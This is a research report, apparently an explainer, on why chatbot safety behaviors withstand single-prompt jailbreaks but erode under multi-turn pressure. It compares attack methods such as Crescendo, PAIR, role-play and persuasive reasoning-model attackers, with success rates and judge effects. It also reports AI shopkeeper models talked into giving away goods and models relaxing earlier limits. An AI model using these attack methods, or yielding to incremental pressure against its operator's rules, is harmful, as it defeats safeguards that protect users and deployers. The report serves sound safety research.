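# Why AI safety behaviors resist abrupt attacks yet erode under incremental pressure

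## What are abrupt attacks and incremental pressure?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to avoid causing harm. The behaviors a model learns from this training, such as refusing a dangerous request or keeping to a stated limit, are called safety behaviors. In an abrupt attack, a user tries to break one of these behaviors all at once, usually with a single prompt that asks for the forbidden thing openly or in disguise. A user applying incremental pressure works toward the same result in small steps, each going only slightly further than the last. Researchers often find that a model that withstands the abrupt attack gives way to incremental pressure, and they disagree about why.

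A harmless, hypothetical example shows the pattern. A shop owner puts a model in charge of sales and instructs it never to give discounts. Mugs cost $20.40. One customer asks for ten mugs at a sixth off, and the model refuses. A second customer makes six requests in turn, and the model agrees to each. He first asks it to drop the forty cents, which brings the price to $20. He then asks the price of a mug with a scratched glaze, and the model offers $17. Next he asks whether a dented box counts as damage, and then whether a creased one does. He asks to buy a mug in an undamaged box for the same price, and finally asks for ten of those. He pays $170 for mugs that list at $204, which is the discount the first customer was refused.

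Nobody used the word "discount". A supervisor who read only the sixth request would see a customer ordering ten mugs at a price the shop had already quoted, but comparing the receipt with the price list would immediately reveal the problem.

Real AI-run shops have a messier record. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store for its staff. The model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But over workplace chat, staff talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the discounts, the model announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is weak evidence about pacing, because the refused and granted requests differed in kind as well as in speed. Safety training targets harmful substances and has little to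 do with store pricing.

Later that year the same project moved to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Futurism quotes the model telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", but it later approved one. According to Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, which To Vima republished, a reporter needed more than 140 messages to persuade the model to hold a giveaway. A colleague then cited an obviously fake company rule and demanded that the model stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The first attempt had taken hours. The second resembled an abrupt attack, but it came after the model had already agreed to free goods once. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the model may have lost track of its goals as its history filled up, and Anthropic said this version had fewer guardrails than its public ones. For the trials in Anthropic's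 own offices, its *Project Vend* (2025) suggests that training to be helpful may have left the models acting like a friend who wants to be nice. Newer models ran the shop better but could still be persuaded.

### How training produces a refusal

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn the text it receives into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining on general text sets the weights first. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the usual next stage. Developers fine-tune the model on example responses, collect comparisons between pairs of responses, and train a second model to predict which response in a pair is preferred. They then adjust the first model toward responses that the second one scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the second model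 and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

In safety training, the preferred response to a harmful request is often a refusal. For example, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses a training set with two harmless queries for every harmful one, and pairs each harmful query with a refusal drawn at random from 20 stock sentences like "I can't assist with that." Training on these pairs shifts the weights until a refusal becomes the probable continuation of text that resembles the harmful examples. This doesn't give the model an explicit rule to consult, so a refusal can be very likely after one wording and less likely after another, or after a long conversation unlike anything in the examples.

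Safety behavior may also depend heavily on how the response begins. Ulurmak and Kurban report that in the models Qi and colleagues studied, safety behavior was concentrated in the first few tokens of the output, and forcing an agreeable opening could weaken the refusal. They do not claim that this finding applies to all models.

Developers also train safety behaviors other than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, whose training centers on the safety of its answers. Developers also put separate filters around a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Fable 5.1 blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted users. An attack on such a product has to get past both the filters and the trained behavior,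 and researchers can learn little about one by testing the other.

### Turns, judges and success rates

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns, any documents, and the new message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a test bench for attacks on chat models, write this as

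rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ the message at turn t, rₜ the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ the history of all earlier messages and replies. In a single-turn attack the history is empty. In a multi-turn attack the attacker can shape it, and the model's own replies become part of it.

Multi-turn attacks need not be gradual. In Crescendo, a well-known method, each request goes a little further than the last, and this report uses the term "gradual escalation" only for attacks that work this way. In PAIR, another method, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites one prompt based on the target's replies. This usually takes about twenty queries, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). Both methods involve many exchanges, but in PAIR these mostly provide extra attempts.

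Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, which can't be interpreted without knowing its denominator. Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of 159 harmful behaviors for which the model produced a response that met the attacker's goal. Other studies report the percentage of attempts that succeeded. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 40 of those goals, the success rate is 40% by goal and 4% by attempt.

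A judge, either a person or, more often now, another model, also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges, the measured success changed substantially because the judges drew the line between partial progress and success in different places. In the mug shop, one judge would say the model broke the rule when it waived forty cents, and another when it sold an undamaged mug as damaged. A lenient judge might never say so, since every price came with a reason. Model judges also have other faults, such as favoring certain lengths and formats, which Ulurmak and Kurban think could distort comparisons between refusals and compliant answers.

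### Three places where small changes accumulate

The most familiar place is the context of a single conversation. A chat model without a memory feature carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so the software around it resends the whole transcript each time and the model reads it all again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, gives an example. The first request contains only a greeting and is 12 input tokens long, while the second contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and is 30. A newer option keeps the transcript on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

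So when a model gives way at the sixth request, its weights are the same as at the first, and only the input has changed. A new conversation restores the starting point completely, so the customer who got his mugs at $17 would have to begin again. According to the guide, a programmer can also write the model's earlier replies in the transcript. A history of small concessions can therefore reach the model in a single request, so pressure that builds gradually in the text may not have built gradually over time.

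Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples, changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when a user starts a new conversation. An abrupt fine-tuning attack is one large or openly harmful training job, while an incremental attack is a series of small jobs that each change the weights slightly. Even a small amount of harmful fine-tuning changed the model's behavior a great deal in one GPT-3.5 experiment by Qi and colleagues, which Ulurmak and Kurban describe.

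An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task, adds a third place, the material it saves for its own later use. According to Anthropic, its shopkeeper kept notes on balances and cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once. Other agents rely on compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so the agent can continue working. Notes, files and summaries remain after the conversation that produced them and are later used as input, often without the circumstances that would explain them. If the mug shop's model writes "agreed price for mugs: $17" in its notes, the next customer gets the concession without arguing for it. In the real shop, many customers similarly used discount codes that others had obtained to lower their own prices after the fact.

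### Four candidate explanations

Some safeguards may fail because they check only the latest message. If an attacker splits a harmful goal across several messages, no single check covers the whole goal. For this reason, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* argues that a detector must read the dialogue history.

In the context, each turn may add a little more evidence that the next request is an ordinary continuation, until the model switches from refusing to complying.

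The cause may be the training data, which consists mostly of single requests. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defense for conversations, describes existing safety mechanisms as designed primarily for single-turn use. If so, a long dialogue would take the model outside what its training covered.

Or a conversation may simply give an attacker more chances to succeed. An attacker with ten turns can try ten times, which would help even if no request went further than the one before.

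The last of these follows from simple probability. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model fails with probability at least p at each turn before its first failure, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5%, this lower bound is 5% for one turn and about 40% for ten. A model that looks safe on single prompts can therefore look quite unsafe over a conversation, even if its behavior doesn't change from turn to turn. The size of the effect in practice depends on whether the chance of failure stays at or above p after earlier refusals. If ten attempts are nearly identical and the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse the rest, which is why Ulurmak and Kurban warn against reading such curves as measurements.

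Li and colleagues also give the most precise version of the training-data explanation, along with some evidence against it. Training on single prompts scores only the model's responses to those prompts. Two models can therefore get identical scores in training even if one produces an unsafe reply at every turn of some conversation and the other never does, so good results on single requests guarantee nothing about conversations. But Li and colleagues then trained models on single requests only, changing which tokens within each response the training emphasized. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the mean attack success rate fell to 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. Since better use of single requests prevented that many attacks, a shortage of conversations in the training data cannot be the whole cause. It may well be part of it, because more than a quarter of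 the attacks still worked.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that prompts that look benign on their own became effective attacks inside a conversation. This finding shows how hard the explanations are to tell apart, because accumulating evidence, a check applied to one message at a time, and training that never covered such dialogues would each produce it.

The explanations differ in their predictions about the gap. If it exists because checks look at each step separately, a check that reads the entire conversation should close most of the gap. If evidence adds up in the context, flattening the conversation (rewriting it as one prompt with the same content) should leave the attack about as strong as before. If the problem is a lack of conversations in the training data, adding them should help. If the advantage comes from having more chances, it should shrink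 when single prompts get as many attempts. Several of these explanations could be true together.

### Resisting an attack and noticing it

People who say that models handle abrupt attacks well may mean that the safeguard resists, so the model does not produce the forbidden output when asked. They may also mean that the attack is easy to notice, so a filter or a person reading the logs would spot it. An attack that is easy to notice can still succeed, and a safeguard can resist an attack that is hard to notice.

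Some abrupt attacks are conspicuous and work anyway. One family uses the model's gradients, which show how each change to the input would alter the output, to search for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing a request when the attacker adds it. *AMT-X* (2026) notes that these strings look like gibberish and that filters readily flag them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. A product with such a filter stops the attack, but the same model without the filter may comply. Because the filter reacts to odd text, it would not flag an equally abrupt attack in fluent prose. The newsroom's fake rule was conspicuous in a different way, since any colleague could tell it was fake, but the prices still went to zero.

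Incremental pressure can also be easy to see. For example, the 140 messages that led up to the giveaway were posted in a workplace chat. A slow approach that no filter flags can still fail if the model refuses the last request.

Resistance to direct requests also varies between models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests. Two months later it found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Single-turn and multi-turn resistance can evidently change independently from one model to the next. Neither result measures how many of the attempts a monitor would have caught.

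## How much more often do multi-turn attacks succeed than single prompts?

In an early comparison from Scale AI, people tried to draw 240 harmful behaviors out of defended models over several turns and succeeded more than 70% of the time (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks on the same defenses were below 10%. People also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models whose developers had tried to remove it. The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 537 jailbreaks (attacks that got a model to break its safety behavior) with an average of 5.4 prompts per jailbreak, or 2,912 in total.

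We can't attribute this whole gap to the extra turns, because the attacker changed too. A skilled person may write better prompts than a program does. One of the study's comparisons partly offset this by counting a behavior as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded. But the headline figures still compare people using many turns with programs using one, so we don't know how well people would have done with a single prompt.

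*MultiBreak* replayed MHJ's multi-turn conversations as fixed scripts against a later model, GPT-4.1-mini. On the first try, 40% of them still worked according to one judge, and 70% according to another.

Studies since 2024 have mostly found that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts. The size of the gap varies greatly between models, and for a few models single prompts work better.

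### Fifteen closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), by two researchers at the networking company Cisco, is the broadest of these studies. They tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The models were tested without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

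Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The table lists eight of the 15 models, ordered by the change in success rate from single prompts to multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
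| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The ratio of multi-turn to single-prompt success rates ranks the models differently than the percentage-point increase does. GPT-5.4 has the largest ratio, with multi-turn attacks succeeding nine times as often as single prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio is only about four, but the increase is 55 points, so the model resisted most single prompts and failed against most multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 has a higher ratio than Gemini, about five, yet it resisted almost nine in ten multi-turn attacks. The other four Claude models in the study performed similarly, each failing on at most 3.64%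 of single prompts and between 12.97% and 16.20% of multi-turn attacks.

These differences are far too large to be sampling error. They also matter in practice, because the best-known safety benchmarks contain only single prompts. Conley and Chang note that HarmBench, the source of the 240 behaviors in the 2024 study, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts, both test models this way. A buyer comparing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on single-prompt scores would see a difference of half a percentage point, although the difference under multi-turn attack is more than 13 points.

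### Where multi-turn attacks did worse

All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks far better than single prompts. Single prompts succeeded about as often against Nova 2 Lite as against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, yet Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models to multi-turn attacks and Grok was the least. (Turning reasoning on made Grok far more resistant.) Conley and Chang don't explain why the Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks. The Nova models may be unusually weak against particular disguises in the single-prompt set that the multi-turn attacks rarely used, but nobody has tested this.

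The overall gap is modest when the Amazon models are included. Averaged over all 15 models, about a fifth of single prompts and a little over a quarter of multi-turn attacks succeeded.

The results by strategy are even harder to reconcile with the idea that small steps wear a model down. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, had the lowest success rate averaged over the models, at 20.04%, about the same as the single prompts. Role-play, in which the attacker has the model or the user adopt a persona, had the highest, at 29.89%. Some single prompts did considerably better than either strategy. One template, which Conley and Chang call Imposter AI, succeeded 37.50% of the time.

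This counts against the simple idea that more gradual escalation makes an attack stronger, though gradual escalation could still work very well on some models. Within each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable models were 79 to 90 points apart, while the strategies' averages differed by only about ten. The choice of model evidently matters much more than the choice among these strategies. The strategies may also overlap, since an attacker who adopts a persona can escalate gradually too.

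### What the Cisco figures leave open

Conley and Chang describe their study as a comparison and make no claim about causes. The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks are different sets of attacks, which may differ in topic, disguise and the effort put into them. Any of these differences could make either set succeed more often. A fair test of pacing would take one attack and vary only how its content is spread over turns.

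The prompts are also deliberately hard. Cisco's team balanced breadth of coverage against known high success rates when choosing them, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn results would also be distorted if the team favored successful prompts more strongly in one set than in the other. Conley and Chang took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing evaluation data and did not judge the responses again.

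A subtler problem is that the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, not conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could therefore mean that anywhere from roughly 8% to 38% of its conversations included a success, depending on how the successes were spread. The upper end is higher than its single-prompt rate, so counting by conversation might erase that model's reversal. It would probably widen the gap for the models that already did worse under multi-turn attack.

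Cisco also sells AI security products, and Conley and Chang suggest that buyers require multi-turn results from vendors or commission their own tests. This commercial interest is a good reason to want independent replication. To their credit, they present the Amazon results prominently, even though these don't fit the report title's claim that frontier models "collapse under iterative pressure".

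### Starting from the same harmful goals

*MultiBreak* removes one of these differences by using the same goals for both kinds of attack. The benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. *MultiBreak* groups the conversations by number of turns and uses a separate system, ADV-LLM, to write single-turn attacks for the goals in each group. The conversations succeeded more often than the single-turn attacks, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

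This advantage could well come from selection. It can't come from an attacker adjusting to each refusal, because the scripts are fixed in advance. The developers trained their conversation-writing models over several rounds on attacks that had worked, and kept a script only if it succeeded often enough across several target models and judges. The single prompts came from a different generator. The comparison therefore shows only that conversations chosen for their success beat another system's single prompts.

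The wider gap at six turns doesn't mean that adding turns makes any given request easier to satisfy, because each group has its own goals. Categories in which single prompts rarely work have the most room for improvement. Every figure also depends on the judge. On one small DeepSeek model, the benchmark's first-try success rate was 83% according to one judge and 27% according to another.

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) also kept the goals constant but let the attacker adapt. It replaced the human attackers of the 2024 study with reasoning models, which write out a plan before they answer. The experiment used four attackers, nine targets and 70 harmful goals. Each attacker received a goal and general advice on persuasion, opened with a greeting, and then had ten turns to attack a target without further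 human help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a 5 was meant only for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, which is easy to misread. It means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at some point. It doesn't mean that a typical attack had a 97% chance of working. The rates for individual targets, with all four attackers counted together, are more informative:

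- DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply for 90% of the goals.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B did so for 71.43%, and GPT-4o for 61.43%.
- OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 34.29%, and Llama 3.1 70B for 32.86%.
- Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 2.86%, or two goals out of 70.

Hagendorff and colleagues also put each goal to the targets as a direct request. DeepSeek-V3 again did worst, but its replies earned the top harm score for only three of the 70 goals. Against persuasive attackers, that rose to 63, the largest gap in any of these studies. Part of the gap arises because the direct request had one chance to succeed, while four attackers with ten turns each had forty. Success is far rarer when counted by reply, and even in cybercrime, the worst category, only 7.89% of the targets' replies earned the top score. But that count understates the attackers' success because it includes replies to greetings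 and small talk that could never have been harmful. The direct requests were also undisguised, so the experiment doesn't show how well a persuasive single prompt would have worked.

A second control suggests that a longer conversation achieves little without a capable attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the goals, with the same instructions and the same ten turns. Only 4 of the 900 replies earned the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential. That is a little too strong, because in their own results Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, got top-scoring replies for only 12.86% of the goals. It often announced its tactics to the target or began defending against the jailbreak instead of attempting it. Skill at persuasion seems to better describe what the successful attackers had in common.

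Giving the attackers more than ten turns didn't raise their success rate either. Three of the four reached their highest scores before the tenth turn. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped pushing once they had an answer. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, and the harm scores in its conversations stayed high or kept rising.

The attackers escalated gradually, but they also used flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in 68.56%. The study therefore can't separate the effect of gradual escalation from the effects of these other tactics.

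The targets could apparently recognize much of this escalation when told to look for it. Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for or escalated toward something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked the targets in pursuit of ten goals, only 5 of 900 prompts produced a reply with the highest harm score, and the average harm score fell by more than half. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the instruction would disrupt.

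### Claude models from 2026

The models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. For newer models, some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. (Anthropic has since released their successors, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually toward harm. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

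Anthropic first tested the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places at the start of the context. On single-turn requests that might pose a risk of suicide or self-harm, its responses were harmless 99.30% of the time. In multi-turn conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately only 60% of the time (±14 points). For child safety, the two figures were 99.90% and 84%. The four other recent Claude models in the card showed a similar gap on self-harm, scoring between 98.80% and 99.67% on single-turn requests and between 54% and 69% in conversations.

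These figures measure how often the model fails a test, not how often attacks succeed. The single-turn and multi-turn tests use different material and grading rules. A conversation fails if it contains one poor reply, and in the self-harm tests a reply can be poor because it handles distress badly. Still, extra opportunities to fail are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If each turn independently had the single-turn failure rate of 0.7%, a conversation would need about 73 turns to reach a 40% chance of failure.

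Most of the drop disappeared on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where every conversation starts with a system prompt that includes safety instructions. There the model behaved appropriately in 94% of the multi-turn conversations about self-harm and all of those about child safety. Anthropic left its other production safeguards off in both sets of tests, so the difference comes from the product's instructions. Anthropic had reported in July that claude.ai's safety instructions also helped Opus 5 in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

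Outside testers found a related pattern in slightly earlier Claude models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Attacks can adapt this way without using small steps, and PAIR is one example.

Anthropic's reviewers came closer to observing erosion itself. In the transcripts they read, the September model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It still usually withheld the most dangerous part. In one test, a simulated user wanted help with a covert influence campaign on social media. The model worked on the ordinary messaging but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and the invented account histories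 that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

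## Is gradual escalation the cause, or are extra attempts and looser scoring?

An attacker who uses a conversation usually gets more tries than one who sends a single prompt, and may also be scored more leniently. Either difference could make conversations look more dangerous even if gradual escalation did nothing to weaken a model's safety behavior.

### What repetition does by itself

When k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The lower bound from *TRACE* then becomes the exact chance of at least one success:

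1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts in Conley and Chang's tests. At that rate, ten independent tries would produce at least one success about 24% of the time (1 − 0.9726¹⁰ ≈ 0.243). The measured success rate of multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 was 24.68%, so repetition alone could explain the whole gap, though the match doesn't prove that it does.

The agreement is luck. The same sum predicts 86% for Gemini 3 Pro, where the measured rate was 73%, and nearly 100% for Nova Lite, where it was 29%. Nothing in the study fixes the number of tries at ten, either. And the formula needs the chance that one particular goal gives way on one try, whereas 2.74% is an average over about 2,000 different prompts. Three invented cases with that same average give very different results:

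- Every goal has a 2.74% chance of giving way on each try. Ten tries break 24% of the goals.
- One goal in ten has a 27.4% chance on each try, and the rest have none. Ten tries break 9.6% of the goals.
- For 2.74% of the goals the attack always works, and for the rest it never does. Ten tries break 2.74%, the same as one try.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread in difficulty. They assume that the chance of success varies from goal to goal according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They also assume that repeated tries at one goal are independent. After a large number N of tries, the share of goals broken is then approximately

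1 − C × N⁻ᵅ

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals are nearly hopeless for the attacker, so extra tries add little. If α is 0.4, for example, doubling the number of tries breaks about a quarter of the goals that are still standing. If 10% were unbroken before, 7.6% remain. Under the simple formula, doubling the tries squares the unbroken share, so 10% would become 1%.

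This method used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that allowing more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt did worse than a specially trained attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Two studies could therefore disagree about which attack is stronger only because they allowed different numbers of tries.

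The same group, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), report in *SEMA* that a single-prompt attack, repeated without any conversation, succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 15.1% of 159 harmful behaviors on the first try and on 93.5% within fifty tries. The simple formula predicts success on practically every behavior by then, but the attack still failed on about ten, so differences in difficulty clearly matter. Even so, repetition alone raised a mediocre attack's success rate above most reported multi-turn rates.

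Tries can also be related because they share the same wording. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, distinguishes between trying new variants of a prompt and collecting several replies to one variant. If half of all variants have a 20% chance of success and the rest have none, trying ten random variants once each will produce at least one success 65% of the time. Ten replies to a single random variant will do so only 45% of the time, because half of the variants never work. Biroli also disputes that α stays constant. In his model, which he tested on five small open models, the exponent slowly rises as tries accumulate, so attackers achieve the hardest goals in somewhat fewer tries than a constant α would imply.

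Both models describe attempts that start afresh, and Biroli excludes methods such as PAIR, which revise a prompt in response to the target's replies. A conversation fits their assumptions even less well, because an earlier refusal stays in the context, where it may make another refusal more likely but also lets the attacker see what to change. The repetition formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low for a conversation, and the formula can't by itself explain the gap in any study.

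### Five attacks under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues tested how much budgets and judges matter by running five multi-turn attacks under common rules. They first ran each attack with its own judge and the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only when three different judges all agreed. The table shows the percentage of the 159 harmful behaviors on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

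| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

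Crescendo ranks first in the last column but only fourth in the first column, where Chain of Attack leads. The smaller budget reduced ActorBreaker's successes the most, by more than half, because it relies on switching to a new approach when one fails. Crescendo did slightly better with fewer exchanges, probably because of chance variation between runs.

Foot-in-the-Door, named after the sales technique of asking for a small favor first, lost little from the smaller budget but a great deal from the stricter scoring. Its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on the same replies, so about four in five of its reported successes counted as successes only under its own judge. The 17.6% may well be too low, because all three judges had to agree and a single overly strict judge could reject a real success. But the other attacks were scored the same way, and Crescendo kept most of its successes.

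Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door both escalate gradually, but Crescendo finished first and Foot-in-the-Door last, so gradual steps alone evidently don't make an attack strong. Foot-in-the-Door plans its sequence in advance and revises it after refusals, while Crescendo and second-place X-Teaming write each message in light of the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues replaced individual parts of Crescendo with parts from the other attacks, and success fell most when they changed the component that writes the messages. Responding to what the model has just written may therefore matter more than the size of the steps.

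Retries still help an attack that already works. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying. The combination did better than both originals on 19 of 21 models, with the budget controlled and one judge scoring every attack.

The ranking also depends on the target. On GPT-5, Crescendo's success rate under the strictest rules was only 18.3%, while X-Teaming had the highest rate at 25.2%. That fits Crescendo's poor results in Cisco's tests of newer models.

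The study's main gap is the lack of a matched single-turn baseline. Crescendo broke GPT-4o on 67.3% of the behaviors within ten exchanges, but ten well-written single-turn prompts might have done as well. The experiment shows that Crescendo's success didn't depend on many attempts or a lenient judge, but not that it required a conversation.

*SEMA* comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns. It gave the attacker one attempt and scored only the last reply, so a longer conversation brought no extra chances to succeed. It trained separate attackers with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns, and success was highest at seven. This is some evidence that additional turns help for reasons other than repetition. But the target was a small open model, and the attackers differed in training as well as in turn limit. The total length of their messages also rose and fell with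 success, so more text, rather than more turns, might have made the difference. *MultiBreak* also gave its conversations and single prompts one attempt each, so retries can't explain the gap between their success rates, though selection still might.

### When attacks succeed at once

If a conversation wears a model down, successes should tend to come late. In two studies from 2026 they came early.

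In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a specially trained attacker pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each combination of goal and model got one conversation of up to ten rounds, and three judges scored every reply. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations. Three successes came in the first round, when the attacker presented the request as legitimate academic or professional work, and the fourth came in the second round, after a refusal and a change of framing. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled into refusal, so the models seemed to become firmer under pressure.

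Fifteen conversations are too few to establish this. Each conversation stopped once the attack succeeded, so persistence could make a difference in only 12 of them. If persistence really broke one conversation in five, there would still be about a 27% chance of seeing at most one such success in 12. Owiredu-Ashley warns against generalizing for this reason, and had planned a study of 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford it.

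The attacker was also poorly suited to sustaining an attack, because it was trained on single prompts. In earlier trials with 30 rounds, it had drifted from its goals, copied the target's polite tone and thanked it for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley then shortened the conversations and told the attacker to stay on task, but it still declined to write an attack three times. Some of the target's late refusals may therefore reflect weaker pressure rather than firmer resistance.

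In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over up to five turns. They tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 543 harmful goals for each model. The median successful attack took one turn on all four models.

The attacker's training makes this result hard to interpret. Its reward for a success was the harm score divided by the turn number, so success on the fifth turn earned a fifth as much as the same success on the first. Because this favored early success, the attacker's early successes are weak evidence about what later turns can do. When Feng, Wu and colleagues removed this discount for later turns in a test on one model, successes came later and the overall success rate fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%. The attacker achieved between 63% and 71% of the goals on the first turn. This weakens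 their argument that the method remains a multi-turn attack despite the discount, which relies on a model with safety training refusing a first request with no lead-up.

Their figures contain a hint that the second turn does more than give the attacker another try. On Mistral-7B, the attack achieved 63% of its goals on the first turn and 91% by the second, so the second turn succeeded on about three-quarters of the goals that remained. Those goals should have been harder than average, so another independent try should have had a lower success rate than the first. On Llama-3.1-8B the success rate did fall, from 67% to 34%. Something beyond repetition seems to have helped against Mistral, but it could have been either the accumulated context or the attacker's change of tactic after seeing a refusal.

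### Putting the conversation into one message

Flattening tests the role of the conversation more directly. In the mug shop, the customer would send all six requests as one list, without the shop's answers. If the list works as well as the conversation did, the back-and-forth was not essential.

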